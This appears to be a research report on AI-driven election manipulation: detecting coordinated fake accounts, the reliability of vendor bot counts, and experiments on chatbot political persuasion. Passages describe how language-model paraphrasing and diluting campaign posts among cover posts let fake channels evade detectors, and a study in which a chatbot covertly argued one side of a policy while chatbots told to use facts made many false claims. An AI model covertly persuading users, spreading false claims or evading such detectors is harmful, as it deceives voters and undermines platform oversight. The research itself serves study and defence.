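Lakmusz's *Young, attractive, fans of football, Orbán and relationship drama* describes nearly 100 fake Facebook profiles with AI-generated personas that systematically spread content supporting Hungary's governing party. These profiles make a fake campaign on TikTok more plausible, but they don't show who wrote the comments under Orbán's broadcasts.

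Comparing the broadcasts with those of other politicians would help show how much repetition is normal, and information about the accounts would also help. Cesarini (2026), in *Four General Elections, Four Information Battlegrounds*, reports that Hungarian researchers found hundreds of TikTok accounts, all opened in March 2026, that used AI-generated characters to promote messages against the opposition party Tisza. Supporters may well repeat a slogan, but it is much harder to explain why hundreds of them would open accounts in the same month and use AI characters.

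In Romania, the European Platform for Democratic Elections (EPDE, 2026) studied viral political videos on TikTok that drew 68,400 comments between 1 April and 11 May 2026. It found that 52% of the comments belonged to clusters of duplicates, and that 53.1% of the 267,799 followers of the accounts behind the videos had never posted a video.

An empty account may be a purchased follower, or it may belong to someone who only watches. Another Romanian analysis, published by EDMO, similarly rated accounts as a medium or high risk of coordinated inauthentic behaviour if they had no videos or had deleted most of them. It found that 993 such accounts followed several of the same political profiles. People who like one political account often follow similar ones, so neither the empty profiles nor the shared follows are strong evidence of coordination. EPDE itself asks whether the inauthentic accounts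 or the genuine supporters came first.

### When a language model rewrites every message

Most of these methods look for something that accounts have copied from one another. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested what happens when a language model words each message differently. They started with 1.07 million real messages from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app where a channel's owner posts to its subscribers. The messages date from March to August 2025, and the channels covered the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts.

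The researchers then added fake campaigns to their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram. Most campaigns had ten channels. Each channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, along with one or four that promoted an invented claim. Because the researchers knew exactly which channels were fake, they could measure how well five kinds of detector ranked them above the real ones. The table gives AUCs, where 0.5 is chance:

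| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Timing | Similar words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, posted within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases, posted within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases, posted over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
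| Paraphrases in English and Russian, over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases of vague claims, one a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Vague claims in each channel's own voice, one a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The detectors for identical text, shared links and timing each worked only when the campaign left that trace. Comparing words worked better, since paraphrases still tend to share names and phrases. Comparing meaning with multilingual embeddings was the most reliable method, and it identified campaigns in two languages as easily as the other campaigns.

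The results in the last two rows would be of little use to an investigator, even though the AUCs look respectable. An AUC of 0.94 means that about 6% of real channels rank as more suspicious than a typical fake one, which is about a dozen channels when there are up to 195 real ones. The ten most suspicious channels in each test included, on average, only one fake in the first of these campaigns and fewer than one in the second.

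The way the detector scores channels explains why the quieter campaigns were harder to find. For each pair of channels, it counts the matching posts, c, and adjusts for the number of original posts from each channel, n₁ and n₂:

w = c / √(n₁n₂)

Without this adjustment, large news channels ranked above the fake ones because they published so many similar reports. A channel's final score is the sum of its five strongest links. A fake channel that published four campaign posts and ten other posts a day would have 56 campaign posts out of 196 after two weeks. If only the campaign posts matched, each link would score 56/196, or 0.29, and the channel would score about 1.4. With one campaign post a day instead of four, each link would score 14/154, or 0.09, and the channel about 0.45. When the researchers scored real channels in a week with no campaign, one in ten scored 0.44 or more.

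The share of an account's posts that belong to the campaign therefore matters more for detection than how often the account posts. The Clemson network's replies about sport could have hidden its political replies in the same way. A detector could reduce the problem by comparing only posts about the election, but it would then have less text from each account.

Lowering the threshold to catch quiet campaigns creates false alarms, which fall unevenly across political groups. To find 80% of the fake channels in the campaign in the last row, the meaning-based detector also flagged 16.6% of the real channels. It flagged 30% of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, 27% of those aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian or Arab channels, and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small (there were only eight Israeli channels), so the exact rates are uncertain. The rates probably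 differ because some channels relay the same sources or echo one another, which makes them look coordinated whether or not they are.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation of the Telegram debate. A language model wrote the posts for 100 channels, each based on a real channel's earlier posts, while real messages from official bodies and state media served as the news. When the researchers added fake campaigns, every detector failed. For a paraphrase campaign, the meaning-based detector's AUC fell from 1.00 to about 0.6.

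One reason is that the fake channels published more cover posts in the simulation. A bigger reason is that the channels meant to be ordinary were too similar to each other. Their typical similarity score was 6.1, about 40 times the real channels' 0.14, so the whole debate looked like a coordinated campaign. Tests that use AI agents as ordinary users, as the USC simulation did, can therefore mislead researchers about how well a detector would work on a real platform. The result also suggests that coordination could become harder to detect if more real people let language models write their posts.

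In some runs, the simulated ordinary channels could see the fake channels' posts. They rarely forwarded the posts, but 10 to 15 ordinary channels in each run restated the campaign's claims in their own words. The detector mistakenly flagged many of these channels too. Simulated channels may adopt claims more readily than people do, but the same mistake could happen on a real platform, where someone who has come to believe a campaign's message may sound just like its fake accounts.

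Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest using evidence besides the content of posts, such as an account's history and the direction in which claims spread. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, also calls account history a promising signal because it is harder to fake than text.

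## How far a bot count can be trusted

Detectors produce a list of suspicious accounts, whether they analyze wording, timing or coordination. Reporters covering elections usually want a number, such as "one in five accounts is fake". To turn the list into a number, someone has to define "fake", choose which accounts to examine and allow for the detector's mistakes. An error in any of these steps can easily double or halve the result.

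### Correcting for false alarms

Suppose 10,000 accounts join an election debate and 500 of them are bots. A detector with a recall of 90% catches 450 of the bots. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags 5% of the 9,500 real people, which is 475.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Real people | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

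Only 450 of the 925 flags are correct, so the precision is 49%. A journalist who reported the flagged share would write that 9% of the accounts were bots, almost twice the true figure. If there were no bots, the same detector would still flag 500 people, and the journalist would report that 5% of the accounts were bots.

Anyone who knows the detector's recall and specificity can correct for this. The flagged share, f, consists of the bots it catches plus the people it wrongly flags. If p is the true share of bots, then:

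f = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives:

p = (f + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, that is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05, which recovers the true 5%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

The correction gives a better total, but it doesn't identify which of the 925 accounts are bots. It also needs accurate error rates. Suppose the developers had estimated specificity by running the detector on 200 genuine accounts, and it wrongly flagged ten. With the usual margin of error, the specificity could be anywhere from about 91% to 97%, and the corrected share of bots from under 1% to over 7%.

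If a developer publishes precision instead of specificity, the calculation is shorter. The true number of bots is the number flagged × precision / recall. Two Six Technologies' figures are 86% precision and 83% recall, which give a multiplier of 1.04, so false alarms and misses nearly cancel out. But the multiplier might be wrong for a group of accounts with a different proportion of bots from the test data.

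### The Australian and Georgian figures

Two widely reported election figures come from Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells disinformation detection to businesses and governments. The first concerns Australia's May 2025 election. Giannini, in *Federal election*, reports that almost one in five of the accounts Cyabra analysed in X discussions that March were fake. Hollingworth, in *5 elections in 2 months reveal startlingly familiar electoral interference playbooks*, puts the figure at 17% for accounts discussing Labor and 18% for those discussing the opposition Coalition.

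The second figure is from Georgia's 2026 race for governor. According to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026), during periods that included debate week, Cyabra classified the accounts behind as many as one in four replies on X as inauthentic. The company also found hundreds of accounts with signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another, but did not establish who ran them.

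Cyabra's *Online Manipulation Ahead of Australia's 2025 Elections* (2025), the company's public summary, gives the 17% figure but no error rate, sample size or explanation of how Cyabra chose the profiles. Its one-line summaries of its US midterm work, which appear alongside Cyabra's *Inauthentic Activity in the Run-up to Election Day 2026*, don't include error rates either. The best an outsider can do is to try a range. The table assumes a recall of 90% and shows what the true share would be at different levels of specificity:

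| Specificity | Australia, 17% of accounts flagged | Georgia, 25% of replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18% | 27% |
| 95% | 14% | 24% |
| 90% | 9% | 19% |
| 85% | 3% | 13% |
| 83% | 0% | 11% |

For Georgia, the error rates have to apply to replies, not accounts, because a wrongly flagged person who writes 50 replies adds 50 to the count. The table doesn't show that Cyabra's figures are wrong. With a specificity of 99%, they would be slightly too low, but with 90%, more than half the flagged Australian accounts would belong to real people.

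The nearest thing to an independent test comes from Norway. In August 2025, before a general election, Cyabra said it had found 269 fake profiles attacking the prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and that over a third of the profiles spreading a negative image of him were fake. Its report showed 12 anonymised example posts, but the images linked to the original posts. Journalists followed the links and found that at least four of the 12 profiles were authentic, according to Faktisk.no's *Israeli AI firm claims fake profiles targeted Norwegian PM*. One belonged to Chris Vonholm, who used his full name and photograph and confirmed that he had called Støre a "pathetic little man". Within an hour, the journalists had identified another profile's owner from his photographs of the neighbourhood.

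Twelve examples picked by Cyabra can't give a reliable error rate, and Faktisk.no did not establish who ran the other eight. Still, Cyabra presumably chose examples it was confident about, so four mistakes among them is a bad sign. The company did not answer the journalists' questions or give them its list of accounts. Eskil Grendahl Sivertsen, who studies influence operations at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, said nobody could verify the findings without the company's methods and criteria.

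Experts in Nepal had similar complaints about Cyabra's study of the country's youth protests in September 2025. Ray (2025) reports in *Cyabra report on Nepal Gen Z protest comes under scrutiny* that the company had not defined "fake" and seemed to have counted anonymous accounts as fake. Rajib Subba, a former senior police officer who researches cybersecurity, pointed out that Nepalis may hide their names to protect their jobs or their safety, so an anonymous account isn't necessarily inauthentic.

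Cyabra's chief executive told Fox Business' *New tool from Cyabra uses AI to crack down on bots* that one of the company's tools uses about 800 machine-learning parameters. Cyabra's advice to the public, *How to spot fake social media profile*, calls polarising content "perhaps the biggest giveaway" of a bot. If the company's software relies heavily on that clue, it will wrongly flag more people in a heated election than in an ordinary week. Hollingworth reports Cyabra's estimate that fake profiles normally make up 5% to 12% of online conversations but as much as 50% during elections. Bot operators have more reason to be active during elections, but the software could also produce part of the rise by mistaking angry voters for bots.

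The company's share prospectus, Trailblazer Holdings' *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), warns investors that its algorithms "may be flawed" or rely on biased or insufficient data. Prospectuses routinely list such risks, so the warning does not admit any particular error. The prospectus also shows that Cyabra earns most of its revenue from subscriptions, so the company has a commercial interest in the public taking the problem seriously.

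### Accounts, posts and replies

The Australian figure is a share of accounts and the Georgian one is a share of replies, so comparing them can't show that Georgia had the bigger problem. If five bots in a debate write 20 replies each and 95 people write three each, bots make up 5% of the accounts but write 26% of the replies (100 of 385). Bots can also make up a larger share of accounts than of replies, which happens when many fake accounts post only once.

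In Nepal, Cyabra classified 34% of the 3,685 sampled X profiles as inauthentic. These profiles accounted for 11.5% of engagements, such as likes and comments, and 14% of "potential reach". Potential reach usually counts everyone who could have seen a post, such as all of an account's followers. Here it came to 326 million potential views, more than ten times Nepal's population. A newspaper could quote 34%, 14% or 11.5% and accurately describe what Cyabra reported.

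The count depends just as much on which accounts are sampled. The Jerusalem Post reports that Cyabra judged 40% of sampled followers of Jackson Hinkle, a pro-Russian American influencer, to be fake, but only 17% of sampled users who had interacted with him. During the Australian campaign, Cyabra examined replies to one suspicious account that attacked the opposition leader, Peter Dutton. Shepparton News reports that Cyabra judged almost one in three of the more than 2,600 profiles commenting there to be fake, compared with fewer than one in five in the wider debate.

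Cyabra's *Midterms 2022 Overview* put inauthentic activity at 6% to 9% in tweets about Georgia's Senate race. The 2026 figure is for a different contest, covers replies, and is the highest level Cyabra found, not an average, so the two figures don't show that the problem has tripled.

A bigger sample doesn't correct for people wrongly flagged as bots or for a badly chosen conversation. With 3,685 randomly chosen accounts, the margin of sampling error on a figure of 34% would be only about 1.5 percentage points, but these two problems can shift the figure by far more.

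### The dispute over Botometer

Academic researchers have argued about the same problems for years, mostly over Botometer, a tool that scores Twitter accounts on how automated they appear. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Bot or Not* (2020), communication researcher Jonas Kaiser says colleagues regularly announced that some percentage of the accounts around a hashtag were bots. He says he and Adrian Rauchfleisch published their work to publicly question such claims.

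In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) collected Botometer's scores for 4,134 accounts daily for three months in 2019. The human accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament. Many of the bots openly described themselves as bots, and the rest of the accounts came from a collection labelled by Botometer's developers. The researchers resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, matching an earlier estimate for Twitter as a whole. They then applied two cut-offs from published studies, one for Botometer's score and one for its separate estimate of the probability that an account is automated.

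| Cut-off | Accounts tested | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.76 | All | 59% | 20% |
| Score of 0.76 | German politicians and bots | 24% | 10% |
| Probability of 0.25 | All | 55% | 29% |
| Probability of 0.25 | German politicians and bots | 30% | 18% |

The results in the first row imply that when 15% of the accounts were bots, Botometer would have flagged only about 5% of all accounts, and four in ten of those flagged would have been human. If only 1% of accounts had been bots, the same recall and specificity would have produced a count of about 2.6%, and fewer than one flag in ten would have been right. The same detector can therefore undercount or overcount bots depending on the share of accounts that are bots, which is what the researcher is trying to find out.

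The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the bots that the researchers had collected themselves and 7% of the German politicians were above the 0.76 cut-off on some days and below it on others. Two teams studying the same accounts in different weeks could therefore get different bot counts.

Botometer's developers objected that some of the German politicians might really have automated part of their activity. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then examined the 27 politicians who scored above 0.76. Only one showed any automation, having set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter automatically, and most of the others had hardly used their accounts. The developers also released a fourth version, which Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept is better overall, though they think it is still weak in languages other than English and vulnerable to changes over time.

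The developers had also warned users against treating every account above an arbitrary score as a bot. One alternative is to look at the distribution of scores across a whole debate. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser reject this too, because groups with the same share of bots produced quite different distributions.

Their own test is limited because politicians are unusual users and self-declared bots have little in common with covert political accounts. The 59% is therefore not Botometer's precision in any real election debate. The researchers chose clear-cut cases because they expected a detector to classify them easily, but a classifier can also misclassify an account simply because nothing like it was in the training data.

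Gallwitz and Kreil inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and found no social bots among them. Most of the accounts clearly belonged to people who used Twitter in ordinary ways. The two sides define "bot" somewhat differently. Botometer is designed to detect automation of any kind, whereas Gallwitz and Kreil were looking for automated accounts that malicious operators use to manipulate opinion. If Botometer flagged a newspaper's automatic feed, the result would be correct under the broader definition but a false alarm under Gallwitz and Kreil's.

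Manual checks can often confirm that an account belongs to a real person, as Faktisk.no's did, but they may miss a well-made fake. Finding no bots therefore doesn't prove there are none, and the fox8 network shows that covert bots do exist. But that doesn't make the published counts reliable if most of the accounts in them show no trace of automation.

Chris Hays and colleagues offered an explanation for why some bot detectors do very well in tests but badly elsewhere, in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets for Twitter Bot Detection* (2023). They trained very simple programs that classify an account using only a few yes-or-no questions. On most public datasets, these programs did nearly as well as the best detectors, which suggests that the datasets were too easy. Detectors trained on some datasets also did poorly on others, even when the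 researchers combined several datasets for training.

Test results remain hard to interpret now that language models are in use. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, a survey of the field by Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reports that accuracy exceeded 98% in some studies, while in others up to 29.6% of bots enhanced with language models evaded detection.

Two of Botometer's developers, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, helped write *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2025), which describes a field plagued by "widespread biases, hyped results, and misconceptions". The developers and their critics now agree on a good deal. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser don't call Botometer a bad tool and would still use it as one step in an investigation where people examine the accounts, and the developers also advise checking it against labelled accounts from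 the debate under study. The critics have the stronger case on bot counts made without this check, including those in much of the early research on bots in elections.

### Where ground truth comes from

Every source of accounts for checking a detector leaves something out:

| Source | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Platform takedowns | Twitter's collections of suspended state-backed accounts | Operations that the platform did not catch |
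| Operators' mistakes | The fox8 bots' published refusals | Careful operators |
| Court cases and confessions | The Druking case | Operations that nobody prosecuted or admitted to |
| Fakes that researchers buy | NATO's experiments with commercial sellers | Operators who build their own networks |
| Simulation | TeleTwin's invented Telegram campaigns | How real operators and voters behave |

Takedowns supply the most data, but using them is somewhat circular. A detector trained on accounts that Twitter suspended learns to find the kind of account Twitter could already find. Its recall is measured only on operations that were caught, and nobody knows how many were missed.

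The number of fake accounts a platform removes doesn't show how many it has, either. Facebook removed 1.3 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2022 and 426 million in the next, according to CREST's *How do you decide that a social media profile is fake?*. The share of fakes among its users is unlikely to have dropped by two-thirds in three months. These totals depend on how many fake accounts people try to open and how many the company catches.

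Court cases provide much better evidence about each account because investigators can seize computers and question the people involved, but the cases take years. A detector checked against the Druking accounts might be good at finding manipulated comment votes on a Korean news portal in 2018 but useless for detecting AI-written replies on X in 2026.

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, buys fake engagement from commercial sellers and tracks how much of it the platforms remove. The researchers know the engagement is fake because they ordered it, but the method covers only what such sellers offer. Cyabra supplied analysis for the centre's 2025 experiment.

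### What platforms can see

Cyabra had only public data for its study of the account that attacked Dutton. Shepparton News notes that without the IP addresses a platform can check, it was hard to tell who was responsible.

Facebook's *Detecting fake accounts on social networks with SybilEdge* (2020) describes a detector that relies on another private record, which shows whom an account sends friend requests to and whether they accept. It can therefore assess accounts that have never posted. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of new accounts are fake, and that a certain user rejects 80% of requests from fake accounts but only 20% of those from real people. A rejection from this user is four times as likely if the sender is fake, so it raises the probability that the sender is fake from 5% to about 17%. A second rejection from a similar user would raise it to about 46%.

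Facebook's engineers trained this system partly on labels from other classifiers, which had flagged accounts for actual abuse. So even a platform doesn't have a complete list of its fake accounts. It has better evidence than outsiders, but it has an interest in how large the problem appears, and outsiders usually can't check its figures.

### Access for outsiders in 2026

Public access to data has worsened since the studies that started the Botometer dispute. Researchers lost free academic access to Twitter, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Academic and non-profit researchers can apply to use Meta's replacement, the Content Library.

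Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first covers data already public, such as posts and displayed engagement counts. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches of the Act that included failing to give researchers proper access to public data.

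The second route, open since the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, covers data that platforms don't publish. A researcher at a research organisation applies to a national regulator, which can require the platform to hand over the data. In principle, this could include the login and device records needed to check a bot count. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if disclosure would endanger its security or reveal trade secrets, and it could well argue that disclosing its signals for catching fake accounts would do both.

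Both routes are for research on risks to the EU, including risks to elections. A university team could use them to study fake comments in Hungary or Romania. The Georgia governor's race would not qualify by itself, so anyone wanting to check the figure of one in four replies would need to buy data from X or persuade Cyabra to release its list of accounts.

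## Whether AI-written messages and chatbots change political views

Researchers use randomised experiments to test whether political messages change people's minds, which even a perfect count of fake accounts wouldn't show. They randomly assign some people to a persuasive message and others to something unrelated or to the opposite message, then compare the groups' views. Because the groups start out alike on average, a clear difference afterwards is good evidence that the message caused it.

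Results vary widely. In one experiment from 2026, a single conversation with a chatbot moved support for a policy by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion by another chatbot moved it by about one point. The effect depends largely on whether people are reading a text, having a conversation a researcher has paid them to have, or using a chatbot for their own purposes.

### Reading AI-written text

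In the first experiments on AI propaganda, participants only read text. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues gave Americans either articles from real foreign propaganda campaigns or articles on the same themes written by GPT-3, an early language model. GPT-3's articles made readers more likely to agree with the propagandists' claims. With some human help, such as selecting the best output, they could be as persuasive as the real propaganda.

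Morgan Wack and colleagues, in *Generative propaganda* (2025), studied a Russian-linked website that had adopted AI. AI helped the site's operators publish more articles, and the site covered a wider range of subjects after the change. In a survey experiment, the newer articles were about as persuasive as the old ones.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because language models have improved so much. Later researchers studied ordinary political messages. Some earlier researchers had asked whether people liked AI-written messages, but people can like an argument without changing their view. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) therefore measured people's views on proposed policies, including polarising ones, and found that AI-written messages could change those views.

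Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested whether AI is more persuasive when it tailors a message to the reader or encourages the reader to think the issue through in a conversation. In two studies on controversial American issues, neither approach was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Either could still have a modest advantage, but the results suggest that a bot operator may lose little by posting the same kind of comment to everyone.

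### Talking with a chatbot about an election

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on whether chatbots change people's views of candidates. It reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates on a 100-point scale, exchanged several messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to support one of them, then rated their preference again. In Canada and Poland, the researchers also told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence.

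| Election | Participants | Gap between the groups, in points | Gap when the chatbots avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

The gaps are between people who talked with opposing chatbots, so each includes movement in both directions. In Canada and Poland, each chatbot moved its participants about 5 points towards its candidate on average.

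In the United States, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after discussing policy with a pro-Harris chatbot, while likely Harris voters moved only 1.5 points towards Trump after discussing policy with a pro-Trump one, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a Cornell University account (Waldron, 2026). Some press reports reverse the two groups, but the regression published by Lin and colleagues supports Cornell's version, since the gap between the two chatbots' effects was larger among people who leaned towards Trump.

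The chatbots also affected vote intentions. The share of Americans who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot than after one with the pro-Trump chatbot. Among people who already supported the chatbot's candidate, the conversation raised their stated likelihood of voting by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Both results measure stated intentions rather than actual voting.

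Americans probably moved less than Canadians and Poles because they already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris. This explanation fits another of the team's experiments, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject many voters had probably thought little about. Among 193 people without extreme views, those who talked with a chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked with one arguing against it.

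*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger British experiment, which covered policies instead of candidates. Almost 77,000 people held more than 91,000 conversations with 19 language models about 707 political issues, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to its effect. Extra training mattered more, making some models up to 50% more persuasive.

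When the researchers combined every technique that increased persuasion, they estimated an average shift of 16 points, and 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These estimates are for a chatbot built to be as persuasive as possible, so they don't describe the effect of asking an ordinary chatbot about politics.

### Facts, errors and lasting effects

The most effective chatbots supplied a lot of information. In the British experiment, chatbots told simply to persuade moved opinions by about 8.3 percentage points, while those told to present plenty of facts and evidence moved them by almost 11, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots were less persuasive without facts. In Poland, the chatbot that supported Karol Nawrocki without using facts even moved his own supporters about 3 points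 towards his opponent.

But the information was often wrong. When GPT-4o was told to use facts, the accuracy of its claims fell from roughly 80% to 60%. David Rand, an author of both studies, told Science News that a chatbot that has to supply many facts will eventually run out of good ones. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the errors resulted from making so many claims and were not the reason people changed their minds.

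In all three countries, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported the right-leaning candidate. Lin and colleagues had another AI system score the American chatbots' messages out of 100 for accuracy. Their analysis implies average scores of about 53 for the first pro-Trump messages and 88 for the first pro-Harris ones. By the fourth message, the averages had risen to about 83 for Trump and 92 for Harris.

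The scoring system's ratings of a set of news articles agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, but praise for a politician is harder to score. The system gave 0 out of 100 to both a passage about Trump's integrity and one about Harris's transparency, partly because it rated them as biased. Some low scores may therefore reflect one-sided opinion as much as false statements.

Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month later to see whether the effects had lasted, and 84% responded. They concluded that about a third of the effect on candidate preference had survived, based on how far each person's immediate change predicted the change that remained. When they instead compared the two randomly assigned groups at follow-up, about 26% of the original gap remained, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

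The comparison between groups is more reliable. If someone answers carelessly at first and then gives their real opinion in the next two surveys, the first method would count that as a lasting change even if the chatbot had no influence. One result held up in the comparison between groups. People who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still about 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her, but there was no such difference for Trump.

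### Newer models and campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested whether chatbots persuade people better than campaign advertising does, using models that were among the most advanced in late 2025. Across two experiments, 19,145 Americans either talked with a chatbot about immigration or the minimum wage, or were in a comparison group. On immigration, some people instead watched a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds.

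The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, a technical fault gave participants a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers used a result from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the samples. This gave 13.6 points for the chatbots and 5.9 for the video.

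However, the chatbots had much more time to make their case. In the first experiment's conversations about immigration and the minimum wage, they typically wrote 614 words, which takes two or three minutes to read. For each person reached, a conversation changed views more than a short video did, but the comparison doesn't show that it would do so for the same money or attention.

The second experiment, in November 2025, compared four models. Some received only an instruction to persuade, while others received the British researchers' instruction to rely on information. The table gives the change in the share of people on the chatbot's side, in percentage points:

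| Model | Both instructions combined | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude was the most persuasive overall, but GPT-5 did better with the plain instruction. The information instruction helped Claude and Grok but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, so telling a chatbot to use information doesn't always make it more persuasive. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, though the GPT-5 result is less likely to be due to chance because its predecessor, GPT-4.1, also did worse with the information instruction. All these models now have successors, and their ranking can change with each release.

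The video's result is a reason for caution about all these numbers. The video moved opinion on college fees by 13.5 percentage points in the experiment, but Vargiu and Nai put a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on vote choice at less than one point. Opinions on college fees are probably easier to change than votes. The researchers also recruited people to watch the video and asked for their opinion immediately afterwards, which no campaign can do with the general public.

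### Getting people to sign a petition

People can change their opinion without acting on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots could get people to act. They paid 14,779 British adults to take part in one or both of two experiments, which gave 17,950 responses. A chatbot tried to persuade some participants to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and child poverty. People in the comparison group talked with a chatbot about a neutral subject.

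Participants who wanted to sign had to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and press a button. The researchers counted only people who finished every step. In the first experiment, with 8,000 responses, the persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, with 9,950 responses and different techniques, they raised it by 19.7 points. The conversations lasted about seven minutes.

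Effects on donations were smaller. In the first experiment, people gave an average of 8 pence more to the organisation behind the petition. They also clicked slightly more often in a dull task that raised money for it, but that result wasn't reliable when the child poverty petition was excluded.

The techniques that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The researchers compared the effects across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and across eight techniques in the second:

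| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between effect on support for the petition and effect on signing | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Correlation between how much people said they learned and effect on support | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Correlation between how much people said they learned and effect on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |

Information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight ways to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a chatbot that could combine all the techniques, including appeals to emotion and help with making a plan.

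The researchers had only eight or 15 cases to compare, so they could have missed a moderate relationship between opinions and signing. The eight techniques also produced similar numbers of signatures, which makes a relationship harder to detect. Still, the study is good reason not to assume that a large change in opinion will lead to an equally large change in behaviour.

The chatbots mainly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the petition, but the signatures they gained came mainly from people who did. This matters in elections because a campaign may gain more from mobilising its own supporters to vote than from persuading its opponents. However, signing an online petition takes much less effort than voting, and the participants were already at a screen for a paid study.

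### A chatbot in ordinary use

Most people use chatbots for work, travel plans or homework, not to argue about politics with a machine. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, therefore tested persuasion in something closer to everyday use. They built their own chatbot service, with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

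- For 1,422 people, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on universal basic income, a policy of regular payments to everyone.
- Another 1,106 people used an unmodified chatbot throughout.
- The other 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but at the end had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The chatbot's hidden instruction was to raise basic income only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation, and to add just one or two sentences of argument. The researchers chose this subject because few people have firm views on it and it can come up in conversations about jobs, money or automation. They paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

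The researchers expected nearly everyone in the first group to encounter the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added economic news to the service's daily digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the hidden-persuasion group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income.

Velez and colleagues report the effects in standard deviations, a measure of the typical spread of people's answers, which lets researchers compare results from different scales. On a five-point scale, the hidden persuasion moved views by about 0.05 points and the open conversation by about 0.49.

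| | Hidden persuasion | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People who encountered the subject | 60% of the group | Nearly everyone in the group |
| Typical amount of text naming the policy | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| When people gave their views | At the end of eight weeks | Immediately afterwards |
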